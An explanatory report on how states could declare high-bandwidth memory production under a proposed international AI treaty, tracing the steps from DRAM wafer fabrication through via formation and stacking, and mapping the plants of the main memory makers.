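# Declaring high-bandwidth memory: DRAM wafer fabs, through-silicon-via lines or finished stacks

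## High-bandwidth memory and the purpose of declaring it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made by stacking thin memory chips, typically 8, 12 or 16, and connecting them vertically. Manufacturers sell each stack as one component. Most AI accelerators, the processor packages that companies use to train and run large AI models, carry several stacks beside the processor. The South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM.

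Some researchers want states to monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) under a future international agreement on AI, because most accelerators are useless without it and few firms supply it. Such an agreement would probably oblige each state to declare what its plants make. But HBM goes through several production steps, often at different plants, so a promise to declare "HBM production" is ambiguous unless it specifies which step the state will count.

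### Wafers, dies and stacks

Chipmakers build circuits on wafers, which are discs of very pure silicon, 300 millimetres across in modern memory plants. A fab (short for fabrication plant) builds the same circuit hundreds of times in a grid on each wafer, and a saw later cuts the grid into separate rectangles called dies. Engineers call building the circuits the front end of production. The back end is everything after that, including thinning, cutting, stacking, packaging and final test. Companies usually state the size of a fab in wafer starts per month, the number of blank wafers that enter production each month.

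DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is the working memory of nearly every computer. It holds each bit as a tiny electric charge, which leaks away within a fraction of a second unless the chip refreshes it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a DRAM product that stores bits in the same way but transfers them differently. Its DRAM dies, called core dies, are stacked and connected by through-silicon vias, which are metal-filled holes that carry signals and power between the dies. A base die at the bottom links the stack to the processor.

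High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is faster than ordinary DRAM mostly because it sends data over more wires. A module of DDR5, the current generation of ordinary DRAM, uses 64 data wires, while a stack of HBM3, which dates from 2022, uses 1,024. At 6.4 billion bits a second per wire, the module delivers about 51 gigabytes a second and the stack about 819.

AI models need this because they read so much for each result. To produce the next fragment of a word, a language model of the simplest design reads through all of its parameters, the numbers that it acquired in training. Suppose these take up 60 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022 with five stacks, can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so one pass takes some 18 milliseconds. Through a single DDR5 module the same pass would take more than a second, and the processor would spend nearly all of that second waiting. Operators can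 spread the cost by answering many users in one pass, and a few accelerators manage with other kinds of memory altogether. (An HBM declaration would miss those.)

### What a declaration reports

A production declaration is a government's statement to the other parties, or to an inspectorate, about what its industry can make or has made. The best-developed precedent is nuclear. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) describes how states that renounce nuclear weapons declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and inspectors then take measurements and install cameras to check the figures. In later work at RAND, an American research organisation, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define "declared" as self-reported in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

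So a declaration proves nothing by itself. It commits a government to figures that an inspector can show to be false, but it doesn't reveal a plant that the government leaves out. Baker writes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments tightened the system afterwards.

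A state could report four things about an HBM plant: that it exists, what it could produce, what it did produce, and what it shipped. Suppose a plant can finish 1,000,000 stacks a month, and last month it finished 700,000 and shipped 600,000. An inspector who knows only that the plant exists knows where to go and little else. The capacity figure sets an upper limit on output. Comparing it with actual output shows that the operator could make 300,000 more stacks a month without expanding the plant. Shipment records show where 600,000 of the stacks went. The other 100,000 should still be in the warehouse, enough for 12,500 accelerators at eight stacks each.

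The addresses of large plants are mostly public, but companies treat monthly output and deliveries to each customer as trade secrets. Baker writes that pressure to protect commercial secrets helped shape the negotiation of nuclear inspection rules.

Nuclear safeguards also impose different requirements at different stages of production. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreements require no accounting at uranium mines and mills. Under the Additional Protocol, a later and stricter agreement, states report where their mines and mills are and what they do there, and admit inspectors at 24 hours' notice. Baker explains that inspectors still lack both the information and the authority to verify quantities at those sites. Strict accounting starts at a later stage of production. States could similarly apply lighter requirements to DRAM fabs and strict accounting to finished stacks.

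### Article VI of the draft agreement

HBM appears by name in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban AI training above a set amount of computation, gather accelerators into monitored data centres and track new ones from the factory onward. The aim is to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities before people know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

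Article VI covers production. A new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate the monitoring of facilities "producing or potentially producing AI chips and relevant hardware". The list of monitored activities begins with "fabrication of high-bandwidth memory (HBM)", followed by the fabrication of logic chips (the processors), testing, packaging and assembly. Any facility that the inspectorate cannot track would have to stop making AI chips until the inspectorate can track it.

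In their commentary, Scher and colleagues argue that all this is feasible because the supply chain is narrow. They write that two or three companies dominate HBM, and that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. They add that a large amount of HBM is one feature an inspector could use to recognise an AI chip. They suggest starting with HBM production, logic die fabrication and the steps that follow.

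In bracketed notes, the draft then leaves to an annex the definitions of AI chips, production facilities and relevant hardware, the methods of monitoring, and the list of activities itself. Scher and colleagues have not written that annex. They compare these details to those of nuclear inspections, which each state settled with the IAEA outside the main treaty. The technical body could later revise the definitions without a treaty amendment, unless the United States or China vetoed the change.

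The annex's drafters will have to decide what "fabrication of HBM" means. In the chip industry, fabrication is front-end work, which suggests the fab where core dies begin as DRAM wafers. But that fab may also make ordinary memory, and a wafer has none of HBM's vertical connections until the vias are added. The drafters could reasonably place the start of HBM fabrication at that step. They could also place it at the stacking line, on the ground that no HBM exists before then. The phrase "testing, packaging, and assembly" does not resolve the ambiguity, because HBM makers test and package their stacks, and other firms test and package again when they build the accelerator.

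Other duties in Article VI depend on the answer, including the duty to halt AI chip production at a facility that inspectors cannot monitor. To apply that duty to a DRAM fab, someone would have to identify the wafers meant for HBM or else stop production of all wafers.

The point at which the annex starts counting HBM also affects trade in equipment. A party that wanted to sell AI chipmaking equipment, even to another party, would need the unanimous consent of the coalition's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Equipment for other advanced chips could move freely between parties. The draft's definition of AI chipmaking equipment includes lithography, deposition and etching machines, which DRAM fabs use for everything they make. If the annex counts HBM from the DRAM wafer onward, the United States and China could each veto much of the ordinary memory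 industry's equipment purchasing. If it counts HBM only from stacking onward, sales of the front-end machines would probably not need consent.

Scher and colleagues expect little spillover onto other products, because inspectors can easily tell AI chips from the smartphone chips that similar processes produce. This is convincing for finished accelerators, but for memory it depends on the stage of production. An HBM stack is easy to tell from a laptop module, but a half-processed DRAM wafer is much harder to classify.

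### Other proposals for inspecting chip production

Earlier work on verification does not help much with the annex. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists visits to semiconductor plants among ten verification methods but does not discuss HBM. Inspectors would determine how many chips a plant makes and of what kind, and might examine samples midway through production to check for any agreed hardware features. They could also bound the plant's output from its floor area or number of lithography machines, but that bound is a capacity figure, and in a DRAM fab it would cover every kind of DRAM.

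Baker goes further into the mechanics of cheating. He imagines an agreement under which states report their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and he considers how a state might produce chips in secret:

- It could declare its machines and understate their output. Inspectors could respond with instruments on the production line, checks on purchases of materials, and monitoring of everything that leaves the site.
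- It could hide extra machines inside a declared fab. Here Baker suggests searches, checks of the building's layout for secret rooms, and again a watch on purchases.
- It could build a secret fab. Satellites, the sales records of equipment suppliers and inspections at short notice might reveal it.

All of this would also apply to memory, but a DRAM fab could report every wafer truthfully and still understate its HBM output by lying about the share of wafers that becomes HBM. Instruments that count wafers would not detect this. Baker leaves open which chips and equipment an agreement should cover.

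*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), describes the parts of a production declaration. Key plants register with a central verifier, firms document each transfer and storage of components, and inspectors check that fabs have the capacity they claim. The plants would be chosen by assessing bottlenecks, and HBM seems to be one. But Scher and Thiergart leave the details of tracking chip production to future work, and their entries on the subject do not single out memory. Baker and colleagues focus on what owners do with large numbers of AI chips and say little about how the chips are made.

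Of these treatments of chip production, only Article VI names HBM, and none distinguishes a DRAM fab from a through-silicon-via line or a stacking line.

### Three aims that may favour different stages

Which stage to declare depends on what the parties want to learn, and Article VI serves at least three purposes.

One purpose is to track every new accelerator until it sits in a monitored data centre. The draft requires states to declare any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A common type of stack with twelve core dies holds 36 gigabytes, so 36 stacks exceed the memory limit. Those stacks contain 432 core dies, roughly what one or two wafers supply. A large DRAM fab starts tens of thousands of wafers a month or more, and its yield varies, so a wafer count could hardly reveal a loss that small. Finished stacks are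 separate objects that an inspector can count, and each model of accelerator takes a fixed number of them. For tracking, it is therefore better to declare the output and shipments of finished stacks. The HBM count would not have to catch every theft alone, because diverted stacks are no use for AI without processors, which Article VI also covers.

Another purpose is to cap production. The Executive Council could limit the number of AI chips made in a year, so that owners can replace ageing chips and expand modestly but nobody can build up a stockpile. An annual total can be useful despite errors that would make it impossible to track single accelerators. It would matter if a tenth of the year's output were missing, but not if 36 stacks were. Figures from an earlier stage of production might therefore be good enough, and they would be available months before the accelerators. However, a cap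 on accelerators is hard to convert into an amount of HBM, because designs use different amounts. An H100 carries 80 gigabytes, while some later Nvidia accelerators carry 288 gigabytes in eight stacks of 36. A cap of one million accelerators could thus correspond to 80 million or 288 million gigabytes of HBM. If the cap applies to accelerators alone, a state could also comply with it while stockpiling HBM stacks.

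The remaining purpose is to warn of a rapid build-up after a state withdraws. Under the draft, a state that leaves must give 12 months' notice and in that time surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues recognise that it might not comply; North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. They would be especially concerned about a country that joins, builds up an AI chip supply chain and then withdraws.

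Last year's output of stacks is a poor guide to that danger. The other parties would want to know how much HBM the state could make in the year after it left. That depends on idle lines, stored dies and stacks, and DRAM fabs that make ordinary memory today but could switch to HBM. The state might truthfully declare zero HBM output from such a fab for a decade. Article VI covers the fab only because of the word "potentially", and only if the annex includes DRAM wafer production. How much warning the fab's capacity figure would give the other parties depends on how quickly the fab could switch, and on whether the supply of wafers or of via and stacking lines would limit the state's HBM output.

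## How a DRAM wafer becomes an HBM stack

Most of the work in making an HBM stack is ordinary DRAM manufacturing. According to *HBM*, an article by Applied Materials, an American supplier of chipmaking equipment, a conventional DRAM goes through about 700 process steps and HBM adds about 19. These extra steps, which come before stacking, create the vias and the metal contacts on both faces of the wafer.

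The added steps lengthen production. In 2024 the market-research firm TrendForce estimated that HBM takes 1.5 to 2 months longer to make than DDR5, and more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging, as I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* reports. A wafer that enters the fab in January therefore ends up in finished stacks in July or later. Any comparison of a state's wafer starts with its output of stacks should allow for that delay.

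### Memory circuits, vias and upper wiring

HBM and DDR5 start from the same blank wafers. The longest part of production also uses the same kinds of machine for both, so an inspector cannot tell from this equipment which product a fab is making. These machines deposit, pattern and etch thin layers of material to build transistors, which act as switches, and capacitors, which store each bit as an electric charge.

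An HBM core die differs in design from a DDR5 die because it sets aside area for vias. TrendForce estimates that the HBM die is 35 to 45 percent larger than a DDR5 die of the same capacity made on the same process. Under a microscope, a patterned HBM wafer would show fewer and larger dies, with areas free of memory cells where the vias will go. But wafers travel through a fab in closed boxes, so an inspector would probably rely on the operator's record of which design is on each batch.

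A manufacturer can form the vias at three different points. Patel, Xie and Koch (2024), in *Hybrid Bonding Process Flow*, define them as follows:

- Via-first: before the transistors.
- Via-middle: after the transistors, but before the metal wiring that connects them.
- Via-last: after the wiring is complete.

When the vias are made largely determines who can make them. Chen notes in the lecture slides *3D Integration* that an outside packaging company can add vias to a finished wafer, but making them partway through chip fabrication (via-middle) requires a semiconductor fab.

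Every HBM supplier uses via-middle, according to Hsu's TrendForce presentation *Advancements in HBM Process Technology* (2025). ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that SK hynix described the same order at the conference. It etches holes in the silicon, fills them with copper and then adds the metal wiring. So a packaging company can't buy finished DDR5 wafers and turn them into HBM by this process. The fab has to commit a wafer to HBM before it adds the wiring, and in practice it does so earlier, when it chooses the die design.

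To form the vias, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, prints a pattern of tiny circles in it, and uses plasma to etch deep holes that stop partway through the silicon. It lines each hole with an insulator and a barrier that keeps copper out of the silicon. Then it deposits a thin seed layer of copper and fills the rest by electroplating. Applied Materials gives the current standard via width as 5 micrometres. SK hynix lists more than 20,000 vias for HBM4, the generation now in mass production. The deep etch is slow, and in 2024 Patel and colleagues believed via formation was limiting HBM output.

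While the holes are open, or the copper is fresh, an inspector could easily tell the wafer from nearly any DDR5 wafer. (The exception is that some high-capacity server modules also use DDR5 dies with vias, so a via doesn't quite prove HBM.)

The upper wiring then covers the vias. Each via now ends under metal on one side and inside solid silicon on the other, so it is not visible from either face of the wafer. An inspector arriving at this point would need production records, a sample to cut open, or some form of imaging to find the vias. X-rays work at least partly on finished stacks. *Anisotropic thermal conductivity of high bandwidth memory* describes a 2023 study of an older HBM2 stack from a graphics card, in which X-ray tomography showed vias in the top memory die and the base die but only smears in the dies between them.

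The next step is the wafer test, in which probes touch each die and the tester records which ones work. DDR5 wafers are tested too, so an inspector learns little from the fact of the test alone, but the test program and the number of dies on the wafer both depend on the product. The test results are also the first record of how many good core dies the fab has made.

### Thinning and cutting

After the test, the maker adds microbumps to the front of the wafer. These copper pillars with solder tips will later join one die to the next. The maker glues the wafer face down to a rigid carrier and grinds the back until the wafer is a thin sheet. The maker then etches the back to expose the buried ends of the vias, adds contacts to them, removes the carrier and cuts the wafer into dies.

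The thinning is extreme because a finished HBM4 stack may be only 775 micrometres tall, the thickness of one standard wafer before grinding. For a stack of 16 core dies, Hsu gives a thickness of 20 to 25 micrometres per core die and gaps of around 5 micrometres. An and Zhao (2026), in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, put today's HBM dies at roughly one twenty-fifth the thickness of conventional DRAM.

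At this stage an HBM wafer looks least like a DDR5 wafer. It is thin enough to need a carrier, has copper ends showing through its back, and receives contacts on both faces. An inspector could check all of this without knowing anything confidential about the memory circuits. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes optical machines that makers use to examine the bumps for defects. An inspectorate might be able to count wafers from those machines' existing logs, if the operator agreed to share them.

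However, the count would miss wafers used for top dies. The die at the top of a stack has nothing above it to connect to, so it needs contacts on only one face and no vias. Patel and colleagues write that makers omit the via steps for these wafers. If dies from 100,000 wafers with vias fill the lower eleven positions in 12-high stacks, the top positions need about 9,000 more wafers that never pass through the via line, assuming equal yields. Makers may not omit the vias in every product, since the HBM2 stack in the X-ray study had them in its top die.

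Until the wafers are cut, an inspector has to follow a batch of wafers that carry serial numbers and fit in boxes of known size. Cutting turns each wafer into hundreds of loose dies, which the inspector then has to follow instead. Some of the dies are faulty, and the line uses only those that passed the test.

### Stacking, moulding and final test

The stacking line thins a whole wafer of base dies, fixes it to a carrier and places good core dies on it one at a time, so that hundreds of HBM stacks grow side by side. In *Critical Challenges with Copper Hybrid Bonding for Chip-to-Wafer Memory Stacking*, Zhou, Kwon and colleagues at Micron give 50 micrometres as an example thickness for the base wafer and say that filling one wafer takes hours.

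Bonding whole wafers together would take far less time, but Zhou and colleagues explain that it would waste too much memory because the maker couldn't leave out faulty dies. If 80 percent of dies worked and a maker bonded 12 whole wafers, the chance that all 12 dies in a given column worked would be about 7 percent (0.8^12). HBM production therefore includes a stage at which the core dies are separate and tested.

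Manufacturers use two bonding methods commercially. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars* reports that Samsung and Micron use thermocompression, in which a machine presses each die onto the one below with heat and a film fills the gap. SK hynix uses mass reflow with moulded underfill, in which the solder joints melt together in an oven and a liquid moulding compound then fills all the gaps at once. The methods differ in speed and in how well they remove heat, but this hardly matters for a declaration, because both start with cut dies that have microbumps and can be done outside a DRAM fab.

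Hybrid bonding joins copper directly to copper, without bumps. This leaves room for more dies in a stack, but the surfaces must be almost perfectly clean. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a particle one micrometre high can leave a void 10 millimetres across, nearly the width of an HBM die. They say the process generally needs clean rooms and machines like those of a fab, and that traditional packaging companies have little experience with many of the tools. Zhou and colleagues found that cutting a wafer with a common laser method raised the particle count sevenfold and left hardly any dies fit for bonding. If HBM makers adopted hybrid bonding, more of the stacking would probably move into fabs or buildings of the same standard, and an inspector would find it harder to tell the stages apart by location.

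Manufacturers don't yet use hybrid bonding in volume production of HBM. Financial News' *Samsung aims to give HBM a 'brain,' while SK builds ultra-high stacks* (2026) reports that SK hynix is mass-producing 12-high HBM4 and that customers are testing its 16-high version. The company expects to keep its reflow method for the 16-high stack, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix May Stick With MR-MUF for HBM4 16-High* (2026). Wccftech's *SK hynix verifies 12 die hybrid bonded HBM stack* reports that SK hynix has also verified a 12-die stack made with hybrid bonding but is still trying to raise the yield. TrendForce (2025) expected the main manufacturers to adopt hybrid bonding for 20-high stacks of HBM5, about two generations from now.

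Some research designs depart further from the current sequence. In a paper featured by the VLSI Symposium (2026), Lu and colleagues at SAIMEMORY bonded eight layers of DRAM to one of logic as whole wafers, with only about 3 micrometres of silicon in each DRAM layer. Samsung has proposed a product called zHBM, which would also use wafer-on-wafer bonding and would put the memory directly on top of the accelerator's processor, according to ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Such a product might have no separate HBM stack to declare, so an annex that defined HBM only as a finished stack would need revision if the design reached the market.

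Today, the maker moulds and tests the stacks while they are still on the base wafer, then cuts them apart and can sell them as single units. SK hynix calls a unit that passes the test a "known good stacked die". The test matters because a bad stack can ruin an expensive accelerator package. According to the conference review *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026), Samsung's HBM4 base die contains a programmable test circuit that can send the memory above it the same commands as a real processor, at full speed.

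A finished stack is easy to tell from DDR5, and an X-ray can show what is inside without destroying it. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes test stacks that researchers built in much the same order as HBM. They then used a 3D X-ray microscope to look for voids, failed solder joints and misaligned bumps. An inspector might use similar equipment to confirm how many dies a sample stack contains.

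### Base dies from logic foundries

DRAM fabs make the core dies but no longer make every base die. Up to HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, manufacturers made both on DRAM processes. The HBM4 base die has to handle twice as many data connections and run them faster. A process for logic chips gives it smaller transistors and lower power consumption. Ahmad and colleagues report that Samsung makes its HBM4 base die on its own foundry's 4-nanometre logic process, while SK hynix uses a 12-nanometre process at TSMC. The nanometre figures name process generations, and smaller usually means newer. Micron still makes its HBM4 base die in-house.

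HBM makers will probably depend more on outside foundries. Hsu expects Micron to turn to TSMC for HBM4E, the next version, because neither Micron nor SK hynix has the necessary type of transistor in-house. Hsu also says that HBM suppliers tend to outsource the bumping of base wafers to the foundry or to the companies that package accelerators. A base wafer may therefore pass through two firms before stacking.

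Some of the processor's functions are also moving to the base die. Samsung plans to offer custom versions that include the memory controller, the circuit that schedules every read and write. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (2026) uses simulations to compare four ways to divide that controller between the processor and an HBM4 base die. Moving only the maintenance functions to the base die did not reduce bandwidth, and it freed some of the processor's capacity to send commands. As designs like this spread, base dies become harder to classify as memory.

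To an inspector at a foundry, a base wafer looks much like other logic wafers because it has no array of memory cells. Someone who had the design or a sample for comparison could identify it by its vias and the layout of its contacts, which must line up with the core dies. A declaration that covered only DRAM fabs would leave out the foundries that make these wafers. Under Article VI of the draft treaty, a foundry's base wafers might count as logic chips instead, but the annex would have to settle this.

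### Via formation as a stage of its own

The equipment industry often describes making vias as packaging. Applied Materials counts it among its "HBM packaging" steps. An executive of Lam Research, another American equipment company, presents Lam's via machines as tools for advanced packaging in the interview *Making sure that AI and High Bandwidth Memory stack up* (Alsop, 2024). Yet these machines etch silicon, deposit thin films and plate copper on whole wafers, as other machines in a fab do. Hsu classes via etching and filling as front-end work, and carrier bonding and grinding as back-end work.

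Under Article VI, a state could classify its through-silicon-via line as either fabrication or packaging and cite established industry usage for its choice. The drafters would do better to name the operations, such as deep via etching, copper filling and via exposure, than to rely on either term.

A declaration could therefore be based on any of at least three stages: DRAM fabrication, via formation and stacking. The first two overlap. HBM makers use via-middle, so the fab etches and fills the vias before it finishes the DRAM wafer, and the vias are exposed later, after the wiring and the wafer test. A count "at the via stage" could mean wafers that have received copper or wafers whose vias are exposed. In any month the two figures would differ by the wafers in progress between those steps, and if the steps take place at two sites, a carelessly written form could lead to the same wafer being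 counted twice.

Companies still have a reason to treat the stage as a unit. Patel and colleagues explain in their 2025 article that a maker converting DDR5 capacity to HBM mainly adds tools to form and expose the vias, along with extra bumping equipment. They say the industry therefore quotes HBM capacity as TSV capacity, the number of wafers per month that can go through these steps.

### From wafers to stacks

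A simple formula connects the stages:

**stacks = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × stack yield ÷ core dies per stack**

Here "wafers" means wafers of core dies, including those for top dies. Multiplying the number of wafers by the number of dies on each gives the number of core dies the fab attempts. The die yield is the share of these that work and reach the stacking line intact. Dividing the number of good dies by the number in each stack gives the number of stacks the line can attempt, and the stack yield is the share of these that pass the final test.

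In an illustrative case with round numbers, a state processes 100,000 wafers with 500 core dies each, or 50 million dies. At a die yield of 80 percent, 40 million are good, enough to assemble about 3.33 million stacks of 12. At a stack yield of 80 percent, about 2.67 million stacks pass, or 26.7 per wafer. With eight stacks in each accelerator, the wafers would supply memory for about 333,000 accelerators.

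The assumption of 500 dies can be compared with published sizes. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, but some of the dies at its edge are incomplete. A standard approximation for a wafer of diameter *d* and dies of area *A* allows for this:

**dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)**

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the loss at the edge. To fit 500 dies, each must be about 126 square millimetres. Patel and colleagues give a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre for SK hynix's HBM3, so a 16-gigabit die of that generation measures about 100 square millimetres, and about 640 fit on a wafer. ServeTheHome reports 12.8 by 11 millimetres for SK hynix's HBM4, or 141 square millimetres. About 446 dies of that size would fit, and the example would then yield 23.8 stacks per wafer. Those dimensions are for the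 whole stack, though, and core dies can be smaller. In the HBM2 sample, researchers estimated about 6 by 10 millimetres for the memory dies, on a slightly larger base die. So 500 is a reasonable round number for a recent core die, but a real declaration should give the actual count for each design.

The assumed yields are less certain. Together they imply that 64 percent of core dies end up in working stacks. TrendForce reported somewhat lower HBM yields of around 50 to 60 percent in 2024, according to I-Connect007's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024). Yields also vary by company and process. Ahmad and colleagues put the front-end yield of the DRAM process behind Samsung's HBM4 at about 50 percent in 2025, though it was improving.

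Taller stacks reduce output in two ways. With 16 core dies per stack instead of 12, the 40 million good dies allow only 2.5 million attempts, and each attempt involves more bonds that can fail. If bonding failures were the only cause of loss, a stack yield of 80 percent over 12 bonds would imply a success rate of about 98.2 percent per bond. Over 16 bonds, the same rate gives a stack yield of 74 percent, and output falls from 2.67 million stacks to about 1.86 million. A state that switched to taller stacks could therefore report fewer stacks from the same number of wafers without diverting any.

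The formula leaves out the base wafers. Each of the 3.33 million attempts needs one good base die. At 446 dies per wafer, that is about 7,500 wafers even if every base die works, and for some makers a foundry in another country produces them. A figure for DRAM wafers would not include any base wafers.

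## Which plants carry out which steps

As of late 2026, the three large HBM makers fabricate core dies mainly in South Korea and Japan and stack them in South Korea and Taiwan. SK hynix is building a stacking plant in the United States and Micron one in Singapore, so more wafers will cross a border partway through production. China's main producer, CXMT, makes older generations of HBM.

The table describes the situation in mid-November 2026. "Not public" means that the maker must carry out the step somewhere, but the company statements and press reports discussed below don't establish whether it does so at that plant. People in the trade may well know. "No report" means only that none of those sources places the step at the plant.

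| Plant | Status | DRAM fabrication | Via formation | Stacking | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix, Icheon | Operating | Yes | Not public | Yes | Not public |
| SK hynix, Cheongju M15 | Operating | No (NAND flash) | Yes | No report | No report |
| SK hynix, Cheongju M15X | Operating, if it kept to schedule; second cleanroom due by end of 2026 | Yes | Not public | No report | No report |
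| SK hynix, Cheongju P&T3 | Operating | No | Not public | Not public | Yes |
| SK hynix, Cheongju P&T6 | Adding equipment in June 2026 | No | Not public | Probably, for HBM4 | Not public |
| SK hynix, Cheongju P&T7 | Under construction | No | Not public | Planned, from February 2028 | Planned, from October 2027 |
| SK hynix, Yongin Y1 | Under construction | Planned; first cleanroom February 2027 | Not public | No report | No report |
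| SK hynix, Yongin Y2 | Planned | Planned; first cleanroom June 2029 | Not public | No report | No report |
| SK hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | Under construction | No | Not public | Planned, 2029 | Planned, 2029 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek | Operating and expanding | Yes | Not public | No report | No report |
| Samsung, Hwaseong | Operating and expanding | Yes | Not public | No report | No report |
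| Samsung, Cheonan | Operating and expanding | No | Not public | Yes | Yes |
| Samsung, Onyang, older lines | Operating | No | No report | No report | Yes, for ordinary chips |
| Samsung, Onyang, line 5 | Under construction | No | Not public | Planned, June 2028 | Not public |
| Micron, Hiroshima | Operating; site work for a new fab | Yes | Not public | No report | No report |
| Micron, Taiwan, existing plants | Operating | Not public | Not public | Yes | Yes |
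| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan | Preparing for DRAM | Planned, second half of 2027 | Not public | No report | No report |
| Micron, Singapore HBM plant | Under construction or starting up | No | Not public | Planned, 2027 | Not public |
| Micron, Idaho | First fab under construction; second to follow | Planned, mid-2027 and late 2028 | Not public | Planned, after the second fab | Not public |
| CXMT, China | Operating | Yes | Not public | Not public | Not public |

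Only M15 has a "yes" for via formation, although every maker must form vias somewhere. Because the vias go in before the DRAM wafer is finished, Samsung and Micron probably etch and fill them at or next to their DRAM fabs. They could expose the vias there too, or leave that step to the packaging plants.

### SK hynix

SK Hynix's Icheon site can probably turn a blank wafer into a finished HBM stack, though none of the three sources below mentions a through-silicon-via line there. TrendForce's *SK Hynix Reportedly Expands HBM Production at Cheongju M15X Fab* (2024) describes Icheon as the company's DRAM hub. Cheongju has mainly made NAND flash, which keeps its contents without power. TrendForce's *SK hynix to Build Cheongju Advanced Packaging Fab* (2026) also lists Icheon among the company's packaging hubs. High-volume HBM production began at Icheon in 2015, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth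 Memory* (2026).

M15 in Cheongju is a flash fab, but SK hynix stated in 2024 that it "has been expanding TSV capabilities", and TrendForce, citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that via equipment was already in place. M15 makes no DRAM, so the wafers for that equipment had to come from another fab, most likely in Icheon.

"TSV capabilities" could mean two kinds of work. If M15 etches and fills the vias, DRAM wafers arrive unfinished and get their upper wiring either at M15 or back at the fab that started them. If M15 only exposes the vias, the wafers arrive with their circuits complete. An inspector would need to know which, because the DRAM fab can't report wafers as finished when they leave if M15 still has to etch and fill the vias.

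SK hynix built M15X to make DRAM, and said it chose the site beside M15 partly because through-silicon-via capacity was nearby. It opened the first cleanroom (a hall with tightly filtered air) in October 2025. In January, Park (2026) reported in *With this year's memory sold out, SK hynix moves ahead with $13B* that the company expected mass production by February, a second cleanroom by the end of the year and full use by mid-2027. M15X might count as operating at any of those points, so a declaration that reports a plant's status should say whether it means trial runs, first sales or full output.

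Cheongju also has packaging and test plants, which SK hynix labels P&T. TrendForce describes P&T3 as a back-end plant but doesn't list the steps carried out there. *SK Hynix readies HBM4 packaging push as Nvidia demand grows* (Wang, 2026) reported that in June 2026 SK hynix was moving more back-end equipment into P&T6 to prepare for mass production of HBM4.

P&T7 will be much the largest addition. SK hynix broke ground on 22 April 2026, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Breaks Ground on P&T7 Advanced Packaging Fab in Cheongju* (2026), and plans to spend 19 trillion won, about 13 billion dollars. The company's schedule and floor plan are:

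- Wafer test: about 90,000 square metres of cleanroom over seven floors, starting in October 2027.
- Wafer-level packaging, the work that makers do on whole wafers: about 60,000 square metres over three floors, starting in February 2028.

In July, SK hynix's board approved 7.09 trillion won to speed up construction at P&T7 without raising the total budget (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix speeds P&T7 cleanroom rollout, keeps overall budget at KRW19 trillion*). The company may therefore finish ahead of schedule.

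About 60 percent of the cleanroom area at the packaging plant, P&T7, is for testing wafers before stacking. P&T7 will therefore hold the first record of how many core dies are good on the wafers that go through it, and an inspector who asked the DRAM fab for that number could be asking the wrong plant.

SK hynix's next DRAM fabs will be at Yongin. In *SK hynix to Invest 54 Trillion Won in Yongin and Cheongju*, Song (2026) reports that the company is building the first, Y1, and expects to open its first cleanroom in February 2027. It plans to start building Y2 in July 2027 for DRAM that includes HBM, and to complete four fabs on the site by 2033. It is also adding another flash fab in Cheongju, M17, which could become relevant to HBM as M15 did when SK hynix installed via equipment there.

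SK hynix's plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, will do only back-end work. The company held the groundbreaking ceremony on 27 August 2026. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix to start HBM4E production in Indiana in 2029*, it will ship wafers from Korea, package and test them in Indiana, and supply the finished HBM to American customers. It expects the cleanroom to be ready by October 2028 and mass production to begin in the third quarter of 2029. This replaces an earlier press estimate, relayed by TrendForce in April, of full operation in the second half of 2028.

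### Samsung

Samsung makes DRAM wafers at Pyeongtaek and elsewhere, and does the back-end work on separate packaging campuses at Cheonan and Onyang, according to 서's article for the Korean news agency Newspim, *삼성전자, 온양 가동 1년 앞당겼다…HBM '적층 전쟁'*. Until now Samsung has concentrated its advanced packaging at Cheonan.

In August, TrendForce's *Samsung to Break Ground on KRW 6T Onyang HBM Fab in Sept* (2026) reported that Samsung was building a line at Pyeongtaek for the DRAM in its latest HBM and using idle cleanroom space at Hwaseong to expand ordinary DRAM production. The report doesn't state whether Hwaseong also makes DRAM for HBM.

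Samsung has been fitting out a building in Cheonan that it leases from its affiliate Samsung Display. According to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics to Build State-of-the-Art Semiconductor Facility in Cheonan*, the installation period for the lines, which will package HBM and other products, is December 2024 to December 2027. Inspectors who checked only property owned by memory companies would miss this building.

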